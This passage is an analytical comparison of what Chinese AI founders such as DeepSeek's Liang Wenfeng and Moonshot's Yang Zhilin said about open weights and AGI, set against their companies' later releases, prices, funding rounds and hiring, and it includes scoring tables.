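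Liang's figure of twenty was an illustration, and the transcript does not make clear whether he meant the host's cost or its price. Small hosts probably do pay much more than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models send each piece of text through a few of their many specialised parts, and keeping all the parts busy takes many simultaneous users. A cloud company the size of Microsoft or Google has enough users, so its disadvantage should be far smaller. The argument holds only if every serious host has costs above 6, and Liang gave investors only his own assurance that this is so.

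Some hosts take no sales from DeepSeek, whatever they charge, because their customers would never have bought from it directly. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports an order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. 王 describes European companies that run Chinese models on local servers to keep control of their data. The second group supports Liang's conclusion even without his arithmetic.

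### The price rise as a test

DeepSeek soon put the argument under strain by charging more. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported on 1 July that the company would double its rates at peak hours. In 新智元's *DeepSeek V4“满血版”曝光了！最快明天发布* (2026), the planned price of V4-Pro's output is $0.87 per million tokens at quiet times and $1.74 at peak. The increase that took effect in mid-August was much larger. According to 王, the flagship's output price rose by 350% to 27 yuan at peak. A 350% rise multiplies a price by 4.5, so the old price was:

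27 / 4.5 = 6 yuan

That matches $0.87. If 6 yuan had brought DeepSeek its usual sixfold return, and its costs had not changed, the return at peak became:

6 × 4.5 = 27

Off-peak rates are half the peak rates, which gives a return of 13.5, below Liang's twenty. The peak return is above twenty, so by his own numbers an outside host could now undercut DeepSeek at the busiest times. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the price of input and because a shortage of computing power may have raised DeepSeek's costs.

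By Liang's reasoning, DeepSeek now had a motive to hold back its next model. It released V4.1-Flash in September anyway, under a licence that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) describes as friendly to businesses. Other companies could host the model and sell access to it at once, at any price. The release is better evidence of an attachment to openness than anything Liang told investors. It would be stronger evidence if DeepSeek had had spare computing power, because a company that raises peak prices when it cannot serve everyone loses little if other hosts serve the customers it can't.

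It is uncertain how firmly Liang committed himself in May. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), citing the state-owned outlet Yicai, reports that he told investors DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. That is weaker than his flat refusal in 2024, but "likely" may be a reporter's word. In 李 and 温's version, he calls openness DeepSeek's "original intent" (本意), which describes a motive without committing the company to opening its next model.

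### A safety condition

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek put conditions on its openness for the first time, in a new risk policy. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy restates the commitment to open weights but requires one approval to release them and another to offer the model online. DeepSeek will test every candidate for release without the safety filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights do not get those filters.

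Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the best open model in an area can be released after the usual checks. One that equals the best open model but trails the leading closed ones needs further analysis, protective measures and an ethics committee's approval. If a model matches the leading closed ones in any area, DeepSeek may release the weights only after documenting a sufficient safety margin below its red lines.

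Liang's 2024 refusal had no such condition. DeepSeek itself added the condition more than two years later, so if it keeps a flagship model closed under this policy, the refusal will count as broken. That would mean Liang promised too much in 2024, but DeepSeek might still have been right to withhold the model.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee brings in outside experts only when it sees a need. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) says the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety analysis of the strongest models. An owner who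 had decided to close a profitable model could therefore give safety as the reason, and outsiders could not check whether it was true.

Liang's promise of openness was easy to keep while DeepSeek's models trailed the best closed ones. The strictest test would come if DeepSeek caught up with the American leaders, as Liang hopes it will.

The Chinese government could also prevent DeepSeek from releasing its models openly. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown, since the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but they noted that it creates a framework for tighter control later. If the ministry blocked a release that DeepSeek wanted to make, it would be fair to classify Liang's promise as "overtaken".

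### Yang's forecast and Moonshot's change of course

In his February 2024 interview with Tencent News, Yang said that open models lagged behind closed ones and that the gap did not look temporary, because closed companies attracted the talent and capital. He thought it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open it. Companies that had fallen behind might open their models to disrupt the market, he said, since those models were worth little closed, and others might open small models.

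Moonshot kept its models closed throughout 2024. In January 2025 it launched its K1.5 reasoning model on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, and published a technical paper but no weights. A month later it released the weights of a small model called Moonlight, and in July it released those of K2, its flagship.

Yang had predicted how leaders and laggards would behave, but he had not promised anything. In 2025 Moonshot behaved as he had predicted laggards would, so readers who had taken his remarks as a plan to stay closed turned out to be wrong. R1 had made Moonshot's advertising look pointless and drawn attention away from Kimi, and K2 won that attention back, especially among developers abroad. Yang's remarks described the incentives well but gave little indication of what he would choose for Moonshot.

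K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October 2026, comes closer to testing Yang's forecast. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, ahead of the OpenAI and Google models in the comparison and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58. Willison thought no open model had come so close to the frontier before. Yang's 2024 reasoning would have favoured keeping such a model closed, but Moonshot released the weights. The forecast has still not been strictly tested, because K3.1 Pro ranked second rather than first.

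### The Cursor dispute

Moonshot has attached more conditions to its open releases than DeepSeek has. It released K2 and K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. Under the K2.5 version, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", but the company does not have to pay a fee.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched a model called Composer 2. 王 describes what followed. Cursor's announcement described extensive further training but did not name the model it had started from. Within 24 hours a developer found an internal model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5". Moonshot staff said publicly that the two models divided text into tokens in exactly the same way, and that nobody had asked for permission. Cursor was then taking in about $167 million a month, more than eight times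 the licence's threshold, and its product showed only the name Composer 2.

Cursor's founder admitted that K2.5 was the strongest base model they had evaluated and said it was a mistake not to credit it. On the third day, Moonshot announced that Cursor's use was authorised through Fireworks, a hosting company. Two months later, Cursor named the base model in the first sentence of its Composer 2.5 announcement.

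Moonshot's staff and its official account gave different impressions of whether Cursor had permission. The staff may not have known about the arrangement with Fireworks, or the company may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a famous customer. The dispute was about credit and had little to do with whether Moonshot was open, since K2.5 was available to download throughout.

DeepSeek asks much less of companies that use its models than Moonshot, which wanted its name on the screen where Cursor's customers would see it. In the same week, the Japanese company Rakuten launched what it called Japan's most powerful large model, and users soon found that it was built on DeepSeek-V3. Keeping the original licence file was a formality, but Rakuten had left it out and added it after complaints.

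### K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, Goldman Sachs said that Moonshot and Zhipu could start charging cloud companies for hosting their models, an arrangement it called "paid weights", according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026). Dina described K3 as free to download and host, and said that the labs earned almost nothing from such use. By early September, according to 王, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for up to 30% of what they earned from selling access to its models.

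A cloud company that could legally host K3 for free would have no reason to give up 30% of its revenue unless it also got technical help, early access to new models or an official partnership. The two reports can both be true only if Moonshot offered something like this, or if K3's terms for large hosts were tighter than "free" suggests.

Liang's pricing argument helps explain why Moonshot would want such a deal when DeepSeek does not. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output for K3.1 Pro, about 17 times DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1-Flash:

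10 / 0.60 ≈ 16.7

K3.1 Pro is much larger and costs more to run, so the gap in profit must be smaller than the gap in price. Still, a higher price leaves more room for a host to undercut the developer, who then needs either a restrictive licence or a share of the host's income.

Moonshot also uses the delay before it releases a model's weights to its advantage. Willison quotes its promise of 23 October that "Full model weights will be released by Nov 4, 2026". For those 12 days, anyone who wanted the model had to get it through Moonshot's own service. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November, so Moonshot met the deadline or missed it by about a day.

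K3.1 Pro is open, with qualifications. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model, but the download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence written for the model instead of the standard MIT text. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Under its December policy, DeepSeek would delay or withhold a risky model, whereas Moonshot tried to make one less dangerous and released it on schedule.

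### Zhipu and the charge of forced openness

Zhipu has the longest and most mixed record of the three. It let researchers download GLM-130B in 2022 and opened the small ChatGLM-6B in March 2023. In 2024 it sold its flagship, GLM-4, only as a service and opened a much smaller version. It declared 2025 its "open source year". On 31 March, when Zhang Peng launched an agent called AutoGLM Rumination, the company promised to open the models behind it on 14 April, and it did so under the MIT licence. It also opened its flagships GLM-4.5, that July, and GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, in 2026. But Zhipu has kept some models closed, including GLM-5-Turbo, a faster version for agents launched as a paid service in March 2026.

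Zhang told Fang Sanwen that Zhipu would take whatever form the market needed. That remark describes Zhipu's release record better than any statement about openness would, but readers can't use it to predict which models Zhipu will open.

Liang told investors that Zhipu's openness seemed forced. That cannot be true of Zhipu's first open models, which came out before DeepSeek existed. It is more plausible for its flagship models, because Zhipu kept its best model closed while it could sell access to it and changed policy after R1 had given developers a strong free alternative. But Liang was disparaging a competitor to investors, and the same events would also fit a company that saw R1 succeed and willingly changed its mind.

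A company that opens its models because its rivals do will probably stop when they stop, or when it finds a way to be paid. 王 reports that Zhipu's new licence requires cloud companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before using its model. Zhipu charges nothing for this, but the review would give it a list of companies it could charge later.

### Baidu's reversal

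Robin Li of Baidu was the best-known Chinese opponent of open models. At Baidu's developer conference in April 2024 he predicted that open models would fall further and further behind. In July he called open source a kind of "IQ tax", Chinese slang for money that people waste through ignorance. His reasoning resembled Yang's. He thought closed companies could earn money and spend it on computing power and talent.

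DeepSeek's R1 proved the forecast wrong within a year. On 14 February 2025 Baidu said it would open its ERNIE 4.5 models from 30 June. A few days later Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models helps them spread. On 30 June the company released ten versions of ERNIE 4.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. That November it launched the stronger ERNIE 5.0, again offering access only through its own services.

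Li was defending Baidu's position each time. In early 2024 Baidu had China's best-known chatbot and sold access to the underlying model through its cloud business, so free alternatives were a threat. A year later DeepSeek and ByteDance had overtaken Baidu in popularity, and Baidu needed to attract developers. Unlike Liang, Li gave no sign that he would keep to a policy once it stopped suiting the company.

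### Alibaba's two tiers

Alibaba released its first open Qwen model in August 2023 and has released many more since. It can profit from these models without charging for them because many customers run them on computers rented from Alibaba. Openness is therefore less of a risk for Alibaba than for a start-up that depends on selling access to its models.

Alibaba's statements have sounded more open than its releases have been. At Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu committed Qwen to an open approach and said it should become the Android of the AI era. At the same event, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model, without releasing the weights. Wu had not promised to open every model, and his comparison fits this mixed approach, since Google gives away Android's core but keeps valuable parts of the system proprietary.

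Alibaba has continued to release smaller open models, and TechNode listed the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. 王 reports that the company is considering charging the heaviest users. A developer who relied on Wu's words would have been right to expect a steady supply of good free models, but Alibaba's best model was not among them.

### Words or market position

The table scores the main statements. Where a company made the promise, its name stands in place of the founder's.

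| Speaker | Date | Audience | Wording | Conditions | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | July 2024 | Readers of Waves | Will not change to closed source | None | Main models open, mostly under MIT | Kept so far |
| Liang | May 2026 | Investors | Openness is the original intent and does not hurt income | A modest profit | V4.1-Flash open after a steep price rise | Kept so far |
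| Yang | February 2024 | Readers of Tencent News | Opening a leading model would probably be unreasonable | Having a leading model | K2 opened from behind, K3.1 Pro from near the front | Not yet testable |
| Moonshot | October 2026 | Developers | K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November | None | Weights out by 5 November | Kept, to within a day |
| Zhipu | March 2025 | Developers, press | Agent's models open on 14 April | None | Released on time | Kept |
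| Li | April 2024 | Developers | Open models will fall further behind | None | R1 in January 2025 | Mistaken forecast |
| Baidu | February 2025 | Customers, investors | ERNIE 4.5 open from 30 June | None | Released on time | Kept |
| Wu | September 2025 | Cloud customers | Qwen takes an open route | None | Many models open, Qwen3-Max closed | Kept, because vague |

Nobody in the table broke a promise, mainly because few made one that was hard to keep. It is more useful to compare two ways of predicting, in early 2024, which companies would open their best models. One is to treat each leader's general view of openness as company policy. The other is to ignore what leaders said and assume that a company opens its best model when it is trying to catch up and keeps it closed when it has a lead or paying customers to protect.

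Market position explains Moonshot's and Baidu's releases better than their leaders' statements do. Both leaders argued for closed models, then opened their own after falling behind. Market position also accounts for Zhipu's closed flagship in 2024 and its open ones from 2025. For Alibaba, statements and market position do about equally well, since Wu's words pointed to openness and the company's cloud business suggested that it would hold something back.

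DeepSeek is the exception, because Liang's promise of openness predicted its next flagship release better than its market position did. In 2024 it was a little-known challenger with every reason to be open, so his words added nothing to what its position already suggested. After R1 it was the most famous AI company in China, with users it could have charged and a lead over its Chinese rivals. It now had reason to close its next flagship, or at least tighten the licence, but it did neither.

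DeepSeek had High-Flyer's money and did not need to earn its own, which probably made its promise of openness easier to keep. But it stayed open after it had taken on outside investors and raised its prices. If market position can explain openness by either wealth or need, that explanation will fit almost any outcome.

Five companies are also too few to settle the question, and they did not decide independently, because R1 changed the market for all of them at once. Explaining their releases by market position also benefits from hindsight. In February 2024 Moonshot was a fast-growing start-up with a popular product, and few people could have known that it would be trying to catch up a year later.

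Some promises named a model and a day. Zhipu and Baidu kept theirs, and Moonshot was off by a day at most. Developers can plan around such dates because a company has usually made the decision by the time it announces one, and customers will notice a delay. But these promises cover only the next few weeks or months, and a government or business choosing which model to depend on needs to know about the next few years. Only Liang gave an unqualified answer about that longer period, and DeepSeek has since added conditions to it.

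## Stated AGI ambitions compared with later spending and research

An ambition to build AGI is harder to verify than a promise of open weights, because there is no licence or release date to check. But how a company uses its scarce resources can still be evidence of that ambition. A lab that is serious about AGI should devote computing power and researchers' time to work that won't produce early results, forgo revenue, and turn down profitable projects that don't advance that goal.

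All of this evidence can mislead. The same chips can train new models and serve customers, and companies seldom publish how much they use for each. Outsiders learn how researchers spend their time mostly from job advertisements, which only show what a company wants to hire for. Forgone revenue is evidence of intent only if the company could have earned it, and turning down a project means little if the company had no chance of succeeding at it.

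### Liang's roadmap

At the leaked investor meeting in May 2026, Liang described AI development as a staircase. This account follows the Tencent text carried by 华尔街见闻. Language models came first, followed by chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Agents were the step for 2026. Continual learning would come next, letting a model spend two months learning a job at a company, as a new employee does, and then do the work. Such a model could also research and build its own successor. Robots would come last, and would do housework and look after old people.

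Liang put robots last because the earlier technology could help develop them, though he called the order a guess. He also expected the "singularity", the point at which AI begins to improve itself, to be a long, gradual change.

Reports published before the leak, including TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (22 May 2026), confirm that Liang told investors AGI research would come first. The leaked text is the only source for the order of the steps.

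Only the later steps were a forecast. Language models and chain of thought already existed, and every large lab was working on agents. Agents may have become a priority at DeepSeek only recently. Guo Daya, a main contributor to R1, left for ByteDance in March because agents were a low priority at DeepSeek, according to 超聚焦's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* (2026). DeepSeek set up its own agent team the same month. If that account is right, Liang was partly describing a change he had just made.

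Liang gave outsiders one useful test when he said that a model would have to be capable of continual learning to count as the next generation. Until then, he said, DeepSeek could only make its models cheaper, better and faster. 张 (2026), in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, relays reports that DeepSeek will train V5 on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and release it in 2027. If V5 cannot keep learning after release, Liang will have missed his target or will have to explain why V5 is not a new generation.

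DeepSeek did try to hire for this work. On 25 June it advertised for "Frontier" researchers in continual learning, self-evolution and new paradigms, according to 新京报's *DeepSeek发布招聘信息，包含算法、运维、职能部门等七大类* (2026). The transcript had not yet spread, so the company was not trying to match statements the public had already read. But placing an advertisement takes little commitment, and this one does not show how many people DeepSeek hired or how many chips they received.

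About 150 further posts followed in September, all in engineering, as Tao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*. An analyst quoted in the article saw an industry-wide shift from training models to building systems. Some of the new engineers, however, were to work on the platform that DeepSeek's researchers use. Training agents also requires engineers to build and run large numbers of simulated computers for the agents to practise on. The absence of research posts is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek was turning away from research.

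### Refusing video and 3D

Liang told investors that DeepSeek would not work on video or 3D generation, because neither had much to do with the main line of intelligence. He conceded that video generation was a good business, but said DeepSeek would not enter a field for that reason.

DeepSeek may have given up substantial revenue by staying out of video generation. Kuaishou, which runs a Chinese video app, said its Kling video generator was earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year by March 2025. DeepSeek's entire revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was reportedly about $70 million. But Kuaishou already had the footage and the audience, and DeepSeek would have had to find both. Video models also need a lot of computing power, so a company short of chips might have stayed out regardless of its views on AGI.

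According to *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026), Liang said that V4 and later versions would handle several kinds of media, but he regarded this as a component, not as intelligence itself. DeepSeek could therefore release a model that understands video without contradicting this statement.

Liang had ruled out developing models that generate 3D objects directly, and he has kept to that refusal so far. DeepSeek advertised improvements in game development and 3D modelling with its 17 October update to V4.1-Flash, as 孔 (2026) notes in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. These were programming tasks, in which the model writes code that builds a scene.

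### The missing source for a famous principle

Tencent's introduction to the meeting text says Liang had earlier set out a principle of "no fundraising, no listing, no commercialisation" (不融资、不上市、不商业化). Guiji Guancha Pro says the first funding round broke it. Neither source says when or where he stated the principle, and no interview, speech or company document containing it has been found.

His documented remarks are less absolute. In 2023 he told Yu that he was talking to possible funders, which would be odd if he had a rule against raising money. In 2024 he said only that DeepSeek had no financing plans in the short term. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Nover reports in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* that in March 2025 he was turning investors away because he hesitated to take money that might change DeepSeek's open and free models. "No commercialisation" fits the evidence least,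 since DeepSeek was already selling access to its models in 2024.

The phrase may be a journalist's summary of remarks like these. Without a date, an audience or the original wording, it cannot go into the scoring table and is not a fair basis for calling the 2026 funding rounds a broken promise.

Liang's conduct is better documented than the principle. DeepSeek took no outside money from its founding in 2023 until June 2026, even though investors were eager to buy in for more than a year after R1. Many founders would have sold shares then. Waiting kept outsiders from pressing for revenue, but it also let Liang keep a larger share of a company whose value was rising.

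### Two rounds of outside money

When Liang did raise money, he gave up very little control. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* put his economic interest after the first round at 84.29% and his voting share at 100%. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) repeats these figures but notes that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms.

Company registration records give a firmer view of the second round. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan in November. The new investors' share was therefore:

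(19.919 − 16.447) / 19.919 ≈ 17.4%

At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan after the investment, the reported 105.5 billion yuan would buy a 17.1% stake. The two results are close enough to make the reported sum credible.

Liang's stake fell to about 67%. The 31 new investors hold their shares through a partnership managed by a company that is 99% owned by Liang. Tencent and CATL invested the most, and the others include China Mobile, the phone maker vivo and the investment arm of the carmaker Geely.

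These terms support the view that Liang was financing his ambition rather than abandoning it. In 2025 he had worried about what investors might change, and in 2026 he found investors who would have almost no power to change anything. At least one institution withdrew. A participant in the talks told Liu that DeepSeek disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could exit. With so many others waiting to invest, the withdrawal did Liang little harm.

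It is less clear why DeepSeek needed so much. It lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to 财能圈's *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* (2026). If losses continued at that rate, the 51 billion yuan from the first round would last:

51,000 / 715 × 7 ≈ 499 months

That is more than 40 years. The estimate is crude, because accounts spread the cost of chips over several years, though the buyer pays at once. 财能圈 is also a commentary, and its revenue figures are hard to reconcile. Buying chips would use up the money much faster. But even at 20 billion yuan a year, which Liang doubted DeepSeek could spend in 2026, the two rounds together would last more than seven years.

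One explanation for the first funding round is that Liang wanted to retain staff. He called a stable team the only interest he could not compromise on, and he was relying on share options to keep it together. Guo's departure a month before the round opened makes this explanation more plausible, although share options would not have satisfied a researcher who wanted more support for agents.

Liang may also have wanted cash ready for much larger training runs if chips became available. But a founder preparing an ordinary stock-market listing would also have welcomed these investors. 孔 reports that DeepSeek planned to file a prospectus in Shanghai by the end of 2026 and list in 2027, and that Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture firm Hillhouse, joined as finance chief in September. The first round is easier to explain as funding for AGI than the second, which raised twice as much after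 Liang had said the first sum would be hard to spend.

Liang's own 20 billion yuan helped him keep control over whether to put research ahead of profit. He can now do so for years, or decide to stop, without asking anyone.

### The product department

In May, Liang described DeepSeek's products as by-products of AGI research. By October, DeepSeek had created a department for them by combining its web, app and developer-platform teams with the team behind Harness, the software that lets its models carry out long tasks as agents. Cui Tianyi, who joined in March after nine years at the American trading firm Jane Street, became the department's head and confirmed the change on 16 October, according to 华尔街见闻.

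In 新浪财经's *DeepSeek整合成立“产品部” 加速AGI创新步伐* (2026), Cui says the Harness team also exists to advance AGI, from its own angle, and that only original work does so, not imitating other products. That standard is strict enough to be useful for judging the team's work. Earlier that month, Harness had gained an experimental layer for running extensions made for Anthropic's Claude Code, and critics accused the team of copying. Cui replied that he was testing whether DeepSeek's plug-in design was flexible enough. At the end of October, his team published a prototype in which a dispatcher assigns work to several agents. The prototype has a better claim to be research than the compatibility layer, which mostly makes Harness more convenient for people who already use Claude Code.

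The consumer app offers better evidence of revenue forgone. According to 财能圈, it had about 130 million monthly users in June, and in October it still carried no advertising and charged no subscription. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of those users paid 20 yuan a month. The annual income would be:

130 million × 0.02 × 20 × 12 = 624 million yuan

That exceeds the 475 million yuan DeepSeek reportedly took in altogether during the first seven months of the year. But DeepSeek may actually be giving up less, because competitors offer free chatbots and its monthly users had already fallen by a fifth in a year. It has been more willing to charge developers. It raised its model prices in August and, 张 reports, introduced fees for web search and page retrieval on 1 November.

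None of this amounts to the full turn to commerce that Liang had ruled out for a very long time, but ordinary maintenance could still put pressure on research. On 15 October a fault took DeepSeek's paid service down for almost five hours, and the company refunded customers a week's spending. By early November Harness had 1.54 million daily users, according to 李 (2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*. Such services need upkeep, and 李 expects products and basic research to compete for the same engineers.

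### Robots ahead of the roadmap

DeepSeek's recruitment for robotics became known in mid-November. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 被曝小规模招聘具身智能人才*, headhunters said the work covered robot bodies as well as models, and that the company was mainly looking for interns and new graduates. In that article, dated 2 December, 杨 reported no robotics posts on DeepSeek's website. A day earlier, 第一财经 had reported in *独家丨Deepseek官网正式放出具身智能方向人才岗位* (2026) that an advertisement for researchers who work on images and other media mentioned robotics. Both reports can be right, since DeepSeek had added robotics to an existing job without creating a separate one.

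Liang had also begun to invest in robotics. When the robot maker Unitree listed in August, DeepSeek bought 141 million yuan of its shares and agreed not to sell them for three years. DeepSeek then led a first funding round of tens of millions of dollars for Winverse AI, which develops "brains" for robots, and invested in a company working on robot movement. The Unitree stake equals less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in its own two rounds.

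These steps are consistent with the end goal of Liang's roadmap but not with its order. He had once said it was too early for robotics, and DeepSeek had announced no breakthrough in continual learning or self-improvement when it began recruiting. A few junior hires and small investments could be preparation for a later stage, but DeepSeek would be changing its plan if it gave robotics a large share of its chips before its models could learn continually.

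The recruitment is also poor evidence that the roadmap guides the company, because competitors were doing the same thing. 智东西's *闫俊杰、杨植麟杀入具身智能，开始招兵买马* (2026) reports that MiniMax had advertised for a robotics engineer and that Moonshot was approaching candidates through its researchers' contacts. TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (1 December 2026) reports that DeepSeek was seeking staff to build office and computer-use agents. That search fits the agent step on the roadmap, but it would suit any company that wanted business customers.

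### Moonshot's advertising and its turn to agents

In February 2024 Yang called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. By that autumn Moonshot was advertising heavily for Kimi. Someone who had seen material from an internal review told Li that Moonshot spent more than 100 million yuan on the advertising in a single month between September and December, more than the tens of millions Liu had reported. Many of the people the advertising attracted collected their reward points and never returned.

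The advertising probably did not leave research short of money. Even at 100 million yuan a month, it would have cost about $55 million over those four months, roughly 5% of what Moonshot had raised at the start of the year. But the advertising did take up the leaders' time, as the Christmas Eve meeting in Liu's article shows.

Moonshot's early decision to put long texts ahead of reasoning is more informative. In February 2025 the Moonshot researcher Flood Sung explained publicly why the company had been slow to build a reasoning model, in an account that 李 summarises. The team had found early on that long chains of thought were promising, but these required a model to generate many more tokens, which made answers slow and expensive. Moonshot therefore gave priority to handling long texts, and changed its priorities only after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

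Sung was writing weeks after R1 had overshadowed Moonshot's own reasoning model, and claiming to have had the idea early made the team look good. The admission that they had put it aside is easier to believe because it did not flatter them. Slow, expensive answers would have hurt a consumer product, which suggests that Moonshot's business shaped its research. But Yang also saw long context as a research bet. He compared it to a computer's memory and thought a model needed it to do long, complicated work. He could have been serious about AGI and still have pursued the wrong step first.

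R1 changed the marketing plans within weeks. In a letter to staff at the end of 2025, Yang wrote that Moonshot's products and business would focus on agents in 2026 and no longer try to maximize user numbers. Moonshot appears to have kept to that plan, since it promoted K3 and K3.1 Pro by showing the games, web pages and 3D scenes they could build.

Moonshot's two big changes of direction each followed a competitor's success, first OpenAI's and then DeepSeek's. Yang's remark about AGI would not have helped predict either change, because it was compatible with a focus on long texts, reasoning or agents.

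Moonshot also made 3D creation a selling point for K3.1 Pro, although Liang had excluded 3D generation from the path to AGI. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Moonshot was demonstrating what an agent could do with software, as DeepSeek had with its October update. After developers complained that some of the more complex examples depended on outside 3D generators, Moonshot published a guide to using the model with tools such as Blender and Tripo.

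### Zhipu's forecast and its accounts

Zhang Peng discussed superintelligence on 30 September 2025, when Zhipu released GLM-4.6. The week before, Sam Altman had predicted that it could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang thought the idea was too vague to put a date on, and said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in "one or several aspects" while falling far short in many others. His words were much more cautious than the opening of the Reuters report on his remarks, which stated that artificial superintelligence might be available by 2030.

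The first part of this forecast is almost certain to hold, since computers have beaten people at chess since the 1990s. The second part would be wrong only if AI had few serious weaknesses left by 2030. The forecast also leaves out what Zhipu would do to bring about superintelligence. Most of the plans Zhang described that day were commercial. Zhipu had started selling a coding subscription to developers, was beginning to earn money abroad, and was competing with OpenAI for business clients.

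Zhipu's prospectus gives a better idea of its priorities before it listed.

| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Research and development, million yuan | Research spending for each yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 7.0 |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 1,595 | 8.4 |

Zhipu's spending does not fit a company seeking quick profits, but it is not clear evidence that the company was pursuing AGI either. Most of the money went on computing power, and Zhipu had to train competitive models to have anything to sell to banks or programmers. Accounts do not separate research aimed at AGI from the cost of developing the next product.

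Zhipu could not have gone on like this without new investors. Osawa, in *Two IPO-Bound AI Model Developers Reveal Their Losses*, pointed out that it had relied largely on venture capital, and that American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI had reduced the supply. The HK$3 billion it set aside for large models at its listing was worth roughly 2.7 billion yuan. At the pace of early 2025 that would last:

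2,700 / 1,595 × 6 ≈ 10 months

The listing therefore allowed Zhipu to continue its research for a while, but could not support it for long without more revenue or another sale of shares. That will make it hard to keep to the commitment Tang Jie announced in July 2026, to put AGI research before short-term revenue. Testing whether Zhipu does so will take several years of annual accounts, and a fall in research spending while sales were growing would be evidence that it had not.

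### The founders who left the race

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI and Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan both spoke of AGI, but their companies withdrew from frontier model development. A comparison limited to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which are all still training large models, would leave out these cases and make talk of AGI look like a good predictor of persistence.

Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023. The company's stated mission was to make AGI accessible and beneficial to everyone. In October 2024, amid rumours that some start-ups were giving up on pretraining, the costly first stage of building a model, Lee said that neither funding nor chips would be a problem for China's six leading start-ups if they had talent and determination. Less than three months later, he told LatePost that 01.AI would stop pursuing the largest models, which he now thought only big technology companies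 could afford. The company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba, which took on much of its training team, and concentrated on smaller models and business applications.

Wang, who had founded the search company Sogou, launched Baichuan in April 2023 to build a Chinese OpenAI. Baichuan released several general-purpose models in quick succession. In a letter to staff two years later, Wang admitted that the company had spread its efforts too thinly and said it would concentrate on medicine. Baichuan built its August 2025 medical model, Baichuan-M2, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wang had long argued that creating an AI doctor was a route to AGI, so he could stop training frontier models and still say he was pursuing AGI.

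Two of the five companies had left the frontier by mid-2025, although someone relying only on their founders' talk of AGI in early 2024 would have expected all five to stay. The founders of those two may have been as sincere as Liang or Yang, but Liang had a hedge fund behind him, and Yang and Zhang could keep raising large sums. Lee's reversal in particular looks like a misjudgement of what his company could afford, and is weak evidence of what he wanted.

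### The scores

The table covers the statements specific enough to score, with the four verdicts used earlier and a separate label for failed forecasts.

| Speaker | Date and audience | Wording | Conditions | Horizon | Later conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | May 2026, investors | No video or 3D generation | None | Open | Coding model promoted for 3D tasks, no 3D or video generator | Kept so far |
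| Liang | May 2026, investors | No full turn to commerce for a very long time | None | Many years | Higher prices and a product department, app still free in October | Kept so far |
| Liang | May 2026, investors | The next generation must learn continually | None | Next generation of models | V5 reported for 2027 | Not yet testable |
| Liang | May 2026, investors | Robots come after self-improving AI | Presented as a guess | Open | Small investments and junior hiring | Not yet testable |
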